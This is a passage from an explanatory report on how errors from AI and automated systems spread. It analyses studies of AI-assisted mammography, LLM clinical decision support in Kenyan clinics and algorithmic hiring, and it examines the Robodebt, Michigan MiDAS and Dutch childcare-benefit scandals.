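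Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial's latest results cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. These include cancers that radiologists missed and fast-growing ones not yet visible at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than standard reading, and this reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, while specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening clears) was 98.5% in both groups.

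Under this arrangement, a mammogram showing a cancer that the model scores too low is read by one radiologist instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past Norwegian mammograms, suggests how often that might happen. The software version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. MASAI's rule would have sent the other 12.9% to a single radiologist, who might still have found them. A newer version reduced this share to 6.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the upgrade made little difference for the cancers that radiologists find hardest to see.

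In the MASAI trial, two readers check each mammogram that the model wrongly flags, just as two readers check every mammogram in standard screening. They seem to have caught most of the model's false alarms. In the trial's interim results, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

### A prompt after the radiologist decides

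The German PRAIM study kept both readers and added AI to their screens. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations. The radiologist first read these without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

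After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same. In the AI group, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net prompts they saw, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Here the model corrected radiologists' errors and interrupted them in fewer than 1% of examinations.

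PRAIM's results are less reassuring about cancers that the model itself missed. Two radiologists still read examinations tagged "normal", and in the AI group they found 20 cancers in these examinations. But those who saw the tag may have looked less carefully, since median reading time was 16 seconds for these examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a prompt. In the control group, where readers did not use the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the model classified as normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36 cancers in its 154,891 such examinations instead of 20. The difference is small enough that chance could explain much of it, and radiologists in the AI group recalled women with "normal" examinations slightly more often, which does not suggest carelessness. Even if the tag caused 16 missed cancers, the safety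 net led radiologists to find far more than that.

The study's main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to get through the "normal" examinations quickly, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones. This put more of the likely cancers in the control group, so the researchers replaced their original analysis with one that corrected for it. Several other methods supported their results, but a randomized trial would have avoided the problem. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI viewer.

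Finding more cancers does not always help patients. About 60% of the additional cancers in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. A woman can therefore receive unnecessary treatment even when the model and the radiologists correctly identify the abnormality. In MASAI, most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is a stronger sign of benefit.

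The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested another design, in which AI acts as an independent third reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the two radiologists could not see the AI result, and examinations the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them.

| Arrangement | Cancer that the model misses | Model's false alarm |
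|---|---|---|
| MASAI: one or two readers, depending on the AI score | One radiologist reads the examination instead of two | Two radiologists read it, as in standard screening |
| PRAIM: "normal" tags and a safety net | Two radiologists read it, but a "normal" tag may influence them | A radiologist who has cleared the examination must reconsider |
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI as third reader | Two radiologists read it without seeing the AI result | The consensus meeting has one more case to discuss |

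An AI prompt can't help if the person who receives it dismisses it. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 prompts. They accepted the other 1,077, which should have sent those examinations to a consensus meeting, but 536 of these women were not recalled. The published results do not show how many women in either group had cancer. Some of the dismissals were certainly reasonable, since recalling everyone would have led to many needless tests. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out whether the rejected prompts were false alarms or missed chances to find cancer early.

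### Getting clinicians to act on warnings

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried different ways of giving clinicians advice from a language model. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2024, clinicians could click a button to request advice from a tool called AI Consult. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these visits. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians had at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of them. In 547 visits, clinicians' notes had safety problems before they consulted the tool, and the advice led them to fix or reduce the problem in 118 of those. Clinicians thus adopted harmful advice at a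 higher rate than they corrected their own mistakes, though follow-up found no patient harmed by the bad advice.

An earlier internal audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, as in the larger review, the probability of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool's advice changed between the two periods.

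In 2025, Penda redesigned the tool so that it checked every visit automatically. It showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a serious problem. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but could leave their decision unchanged. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access. For the other clinicians, the tool ran in the background without displaying anything, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen.

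At first, displaying the alerts made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach clinicians on using the tool, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access to the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and made the tool faster, after finding that slow responses often arrived too late to use. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop was due to coaching.

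Fewer unresolved alerts also do not necessarily mean better care, because a clinician can clear an alert by following bad advice or by writing a fuller note. Independent physicians therefore rated a sample of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was 4% and could have been due to chance.

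The ratings also show that the tool missed many treatment errors. Physicians found errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, but also in 34% of those that ended with green. A clinician who took green to mean the treatment was correct would have been wrong about a third of the time.

The physicians who rated the visits saw only the written notes, which were longer in the AI group, so better documentation could account for part of the improvement in error rates. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis.

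Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' behavior may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek more help elsewhere.

Two deaths show how an alert can fail to reach the person who needs it. One patient was a young adult with chest pain. The tool raised several red alerts in the background, but the clinician was in the group without access to it. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom the tool recommended oxygen. That clinician had access, but this was early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

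In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later trial focused on patient outcomes. They randomized 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without essentially the same tool, and offered no extra incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also began only four days after the earlier study ended, and some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

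An expert panel in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified. Penda might have improved those decisions by coaching clinicians again, but neither study randomly assigned clinicians to receive coaching, so the effect of coaching on patients remains unknown.

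## What happens to errors in automated hiring?

When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant usually leaves the hiring process, and nobody at the company has a reason to open the application again. In a hospital, a nurse may still notice a sick patient the software missed, because the patient is still on the ward.

### From job description to offer

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. They describe recruitment as a sequence in which the employer designs the job, looks for candidates (sourcing), screens applications down to a shortlist, interviews the people on it and makes an offer. Some recruiters used AI before anyone had applied, to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics.

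An error in a job description can affect every later stage of hiring. Suppose a language model drafts the description of a payroll job from a recorded call with the hiring manager. The manager said a certificate would be useful, but the draft lists it as required. The recruiter then searches only for people who hold the certificate. A payroll clerk with 15 years' experience applies without it, but the screening software scores the application low, and the clerk does not reach the shortlist. Interviewers award points for the certificate, and the offer goes to someone who has it. Every later stage worked as intended, and because the manager met only certificate holders, the manager has no reason to suspect a mistake.

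### Rejections that nobody reviews

Interviewers may catch a screening model's error when it advances an unqualified applicant, but not when it rejects a qualified one, because they never meet that person. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them qualified, and the model gets 20% of each group wrong. It advances 160 unqualified people, most of whom interviewers may turn away, and rejects 40 qualified people, who never reach an interview.

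Feedback from interviews can make the problem worse. Half of the 320 people interviewed in this example are unqualified, so a manager might reasonably ask for a stricter screen. A stricter screen would probably reject more qualified people too, but the manager would see only that a larger share of the interviewees were qualified.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor whose models score applicants on how they play online games. Between 2018 and 2022, the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications on average. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for staff to read, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They could not see what employers did with these applications, and employers may have reviewed some of them.

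Wrongful rejections are also missing from the data vendors use to build models. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random profiles in the pymetrics database. People the client had wrongly rejected were not among those employees, so their later success elsewhere could not correct the model.

Employers can't easily measure how often a model picks the wrong applicant, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, and several other models did worse. Larger and newer models generally made fewer mistakes, so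 today's models probably do better. But these comparisons were easier than most hiring decisions, which involve people with different strengths. The models also often picked a winner between two equally qualified candidates when they could have abstained.

Better information at the screening stage can help recruiters choose suitable candidates. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments with a tool that interviews applicants and reports on them to recruiters. Candidates shortlisted with this information passed a later human interview more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise, and some of the researchers work for the vendor. The experiments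 also measured success only among people who reached the interview. A shortlist with more suitable people on it leaves fewer of them out than another of the same length, but nobody interviewed the rejected applicants to find out how many were suitable. An employer could estimate that number by sending a random sample of rejected applicants to interview without telling the interviewers which ones they were.

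### Four minutes to choose three candidates

A biased recommendation can determine who gets through even when a person makes the selection. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two were White men, and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), which varied between participants. The résumés signaled race through names and memberships, and the researchers had checked that these four candidates' work histories were about equally strong. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided this candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

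Participants had four minutes for each job. They first chose candidates without AI, then saw three sets of recommendations in random order: one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI but based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 choices across eight high-status and eight low-status occupations. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

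| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| White and non-White equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-White | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI or received neutral recommendations. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly. When the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's recommendations.

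The study's design helps explain why participants followed the AI so closely. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so taking the AI's suggestion didn't lower the quality of the choice. Someone who used the AI only to break ties could still pass on nearly all its bias. Participants would also have found it hard to see a pattern in one set of recommendations, and recruiters who see one vacancy at a time have the same difficulty.

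Even participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant sometimes followed them. Their choices barely changed when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, such as favoring White candidates for high-status jobs, but shifted by 49% on average when an equally severe bias ran against the stereotype. They may have recognized only the familiar bias, which suggests that training people to spot well-known biases will not protect against unfamiliar ones in a new model.

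Before choosing, some participants took an implicit-association test, which measured how quickly they linked race and social status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%, but this was a trend, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The estimate also averages over choices made with and without AI, so it does not show that taking the test made people follow the AI less.

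Wilson and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research. Many reported a little experience of hiring or managing, but the study does not show that any were working recruiters. The researchers excluded the 15% of original trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. The experiment is strong evidence that a person's approval does not by itself remove a model's bias, but weaker evidence about how much bias gets past professionals who have more time and other sources of information.

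### Recruiters who could search beyond the list

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a model's list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 vacancies and divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity and a lower number means women were underrepresented.

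The model's top recommendations scored 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list and did their own searches scored 0.81, and those who used the list and then searched scored 0.85. In this last group, the score rose from 0.73 for candidates they saw in results to 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention to candidates led to fairer choices, which is plausible, but they did not vary how much attention recruiters paid.

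Recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy looked, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could reflect different vacancies. The measure compares women and men across the whole database without accounting for who was qualified for each job, so it cannot be used to identify wrongful rejections. Kaya works at Jobindex.

The Danish results seem to contradict Wilson's, but in both, some of the model's skew affected whom recruiters chose. In the Danish study, candidates whom recruiters contacted from the model's list scored 0.79, slightly below what recruiters achieved without it. The improvement came from the searches they did afterwards, which scored 0.88. These averages suggest that roughly three-quarters of the people they contacted came from those searches.

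Wilson's participants had five candidates, four minutes and no way to look for others. The Jobindex recruiters were professionals who saw about 106 CVs per vacancy and could learn whether the people they contacted were interested. Jobindex also hid names, photos and gender, while Wilson's résumés made race obvious. No study has varied these conditions one at a time. The freedom to search is the most likely explanation for the different results, because the outcomes were fairest when recruiters searched outside the model's list. If so, employers worried about a skewed shortlist may do more good by letting recruiters look beyond it than by telling them to review it carefully.

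### How much recruiters think they decide

The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One said the company did not use AI for any real decisions, but used it to write the questions and rubrics for judging candidates. Another could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved, and felt in control because the responsibility was still the recruiter's. A third saw no need to double-check the applicants the software had filtered out.

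AI can also weaken the interview as a check on earlier mistakes. One recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager may reject someone who interviewed well.

Because many people now use AI to tailor their résumés, some recruiters also said they distrust a résumé that matches the job too closely and rely more on instinct. As a result, they may reject applicants who really are a good match. We cannot tell from these interviews how often any of this happens, because the researchers sought out people who already used generative AI, and only a small fraction of those they contacted took part.

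Recruiters may also put in less effort when the software is good. In a 2022 dissertation that Kaya and Bogers summarize, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". An employer that buys a more accurate screening tool should therefore check whether its recruiters still catch the remaining errors.

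### When many employers use one vendor

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, and this is the main way the labor market absorbs screening errors. Applying elsewhere works less well if the next employer's software makes the same mistake.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share one model that makes identical decisions, the chance is 20%. Now suppose 10,000 qualified people apply to all ten. The employers make about 20,000 wrongful rejections in either case. With independent errors, that is two per person on average, and almost everyone gets past several screens. With the shared model, all ten employers reject the same 2,000 people and pass the other 8,000.

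*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that outcomes become more alike when systems share components, even if they are not identical. The pymetrics data offer a test of this, because the company usually built a separate model for each client but used many of the same games. The table shows the share of applicants whom the models did not recommend for any position they applied to. It compares this share with rough calculations for the two extremes, based on the average rejection rate of 41.8%.

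| | Applied to four positions | Applied to ten positions |
|---|---|---|
| If decisions were independent | 3% | 0.02% |
| Actual pymetrics applicants | 10% | 4% |
| If one model made identical decisions | 42% | 42% |

The overlap was far greater than chance would produce, but far from complete. The figure for ten positions is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Few people could benefit from these differences between models in practice, because 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position.

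One source of overlap is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a poor internet connection would be judged on those results at every pymetrics employer they applied to during that time.

Employers can reject the same applicants without making an error, however. Ten employers with excellent judgment would also tend to reject the same weak candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications went to 108 large US companies, and rejections looked independent across companies. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, and real applicants differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the pymetrics overlap came from sharing a vendor.

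Even employers that buy from different vendors may reject many of the same people. In the work on correlated errors discussed earlier, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had decided independently and 75% if they had all used the same model. Here too, some of the shared rejections were probably correct because the applicants did not suit the job.

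Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics overstate the harm of firms sharing a hiring algorithm. They consider firms that take turns hiring their favorite of the people still available, as in the model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm's second choice gets the next firm's job. A person rejected by one firm can therefore still be hired by another, and with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm.

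This is a good answer to the claim that shared software must increase unemployment, but it leaves open who bears the errors. In the example of ten employers, a shared model rejects the same 2,000 qualified people at every application, while independent errors spread the rejections across more people. A long run of rejections probably harms a person more than one or two, since it can use up their savings and make later employers wary. Concentrating the same number of errors on fewer people can therefore increase the harm, by the measure of error impact used here.

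Hedden and Raghavan also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm determines the outcomes. A single vendor is a clearer target for scrutiny than hundreds of employers, as the lawsuit Mobley v. Workday illustrates. But an audit that pools positions can miss disparities in individual ones. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes this test. When Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately, 10.6% of them failed for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. Guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow pooled figures.

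## How did automated benefits systems turn errors into mass harm?

Someone on benefits can't switch to another agency the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer, and the agency can also take money from them. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, agencies used this power against at least tens of thousands of people who owed nothing, or far less than the agency demanded. The Australian and Michigan systems applied fixed rules and contained no learned model. The Dutch agency used a learned model, but the model was only part of the problem.

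### How averaging created false debts in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients reported their income every two weeks. The tax office held the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. According to Justice Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared this average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, and high enough to reduce the benefit, the software counted an overpayment.

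Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half, during which they correctly report no income. For simplicity, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
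| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | None claimed | A$100 |

The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, for a person who owes nothing. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the demand to A$6,435.

Averaging also understates this person's income while they were working, but the two mistakes do not cancel out, because the person claimed no benefit in those months. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but fails for people with casual or interrupted work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year. Exact employment dates would have prevented the false debt in this example, but employers did not have to give the tax office anything more precise than the financial year.

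### From a mismatch to a demand

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of an official inquiry's report, describes the older process. Each year, staff selected about 20,000 files with large mismatches and a high chance of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

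Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly online and without staff. Recipients now had to find the evidence themselves, from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed or would not help. The department had moved the burden of proof to recipients, who were less able to meet it because, unlike compliance officers, they had no legal powers to get payroll records from employers.

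Many people never replied to the department's letters. It wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts they might no longer check, and officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. A workflow's *default action* is what it does to a case when nobody intervenes in time. Here, the default was to average the person's income and raise a debt. According to the inquiry's report, as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate.

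Replying did not always help. Some people logged on and confirmed the employer's annual total because it was correct. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average it to calculate a debt. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system, or 99,404 recipients, had debts based on averaging.

Robodebt staff had less freedom to consult the original records than the Allegheny call workers did. In Self Employed Australia's extracts, a whistleblower reports that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. An officer might therefore have been unable to use a file that disproved the debt.

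Collection was largely automatic too. If a current recipient did not arrange to repay within 28 days of the debt notice, the department began withholding part of their benefit. It also took tax refunds and sent debt collectors, who were sometimes the first to tell people that they supposedly owed money. The department did not explain in its notices how it had calculated the debt, so people who wanted to object could not easily find the mistake.

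The scheme also grew quickly. The last stage of its trial release involved about 1,000 recipients. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, so each week it challenged about as many people as its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

### Legal warnings that did not stop it

Officials had good reason to doubt the scheme's legality before it began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, pointed out that the law required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, they had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved the scheme without changing the law.

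After complaints were widely reported in the summer of 2016–17, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments were preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission cleared four other people. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

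Appeals should also have exposed the problem. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The department neither changed its method nor appealed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Without one, the rulings helped the people who had brought those cases, while the department kept averaging everyone else's income for another two and a half years.

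The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In November, the government conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

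The government promised refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay a further A$112 million in a class action settlement that Murphy approved in 2021. Murphy saw little evidence at the time that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to demand evidence, then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. They supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

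On 23 June 2026, Justice Beach (2026) approved another A$475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. If the government took money that a claimant did not owe, the claimant can accept a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The court heard that the last individual payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

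Robodebt has also cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. Government Technology reports that MiDAS processed both new cases and old ones from as far back as 2007.

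A mismatch in reported earnings could lead to an accusation of dishonesty. Northern Express describes a claimant who worked part-time and was paid every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the figures did not match, and MiDAS produced a fraud finding that no person reviewed. She won her case after a year and a half, and learned only near the end what she had supposedly done wrong.

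The agency also averaged wages, taking the quarterly totals that employers reported and spreading them across all the weeks in the quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have been working while claiming. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period, but the consequences here were harsher because the agency treated the result as fraud. Michigan law allowed penalties of up to four times the overpayment. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants also alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and treated a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud.

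The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

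The Associated Press (2017) reported an earlier figure of 93%, which came from a review of 22,427 cases and applied only to findings the computer had made alone.

The error rate was roughly half as high in the cases with human review, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of review. The agency did not choose at random which cases went to an investigator. Staff involvement also came with claimant contact, which could itself have improved the findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). And the reviewed group contains only cases that still ended in a fraud penalty, so the table leaves out any flags that investigators dismissed.

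A rough calculation suggests that the cases sent to investigators were stronger to begin with, though review may also have helped. If 85 of every 100 flags in both groups had initially been wrong, investigators who kept all 15 correct findings would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong ones to bring the wrong share down to 44%. That is a catch rate of 86%, well above what doctors managed in the planted-error experiments described earlier.

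Review was weak against the averaging mistake. Of the first 6,872 findings the agency reversed in the staff-involved cases, 72% had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging was the agency's normal practice at the time, so an investigator who followed it would have confirmed the false finding.

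Some of the reversed findings may have been correct, however, because missing evidence now counted in the claimant's favor. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. The agency also reported that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Many of them owed some money, though not a fraud penalty.

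### A risk model and a harsh rule in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefits in advance and later checked whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013, a machine-learning risk model scored applications, and officials manually reviewed those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

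Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked flagged applications did not know why the model had given those applications high scores. This made the model's mistakes hard to catch, because the officials did not know what to look for. If an official had been told that the reason was an unusual number of childcare hours, they could have compared the hours with the childminder's invoices and cleared the family.

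The largest debts came from how the agency applied the recovery rules; a high score did not by itself create a debt. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the agency could reclaim the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 80% of it, and the parents can document only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. A proportional correction would count €9,500 in costs, reduce the benefit from €8,000 to €7,600 and reclaim €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the agency would reclaim €8,000, 20 times as much. If officials also decided that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, the family could not get a normal payment plan.

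Parents could go to court, but they were likely to lose because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

The recovery rule also harmed families the model had not selected. In the case that first drew wide attention to the scandal, officials suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of all its client families as a group. The National Ombudsman criticized this treatment in 2017. Removing nationality from the model's inputs would have spread the checks more fairly, but a family with one missing receipt could still have lost a year's benefit. If the recovery rule had been proportional, the discriminatory model would still have subjected some families to unfair checks, but far fewer of them would have faced ruinous debts. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticized ministers,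 officials, parliament and the courts rather than treating the scandal as a software failure.

### When nobody answers the letter

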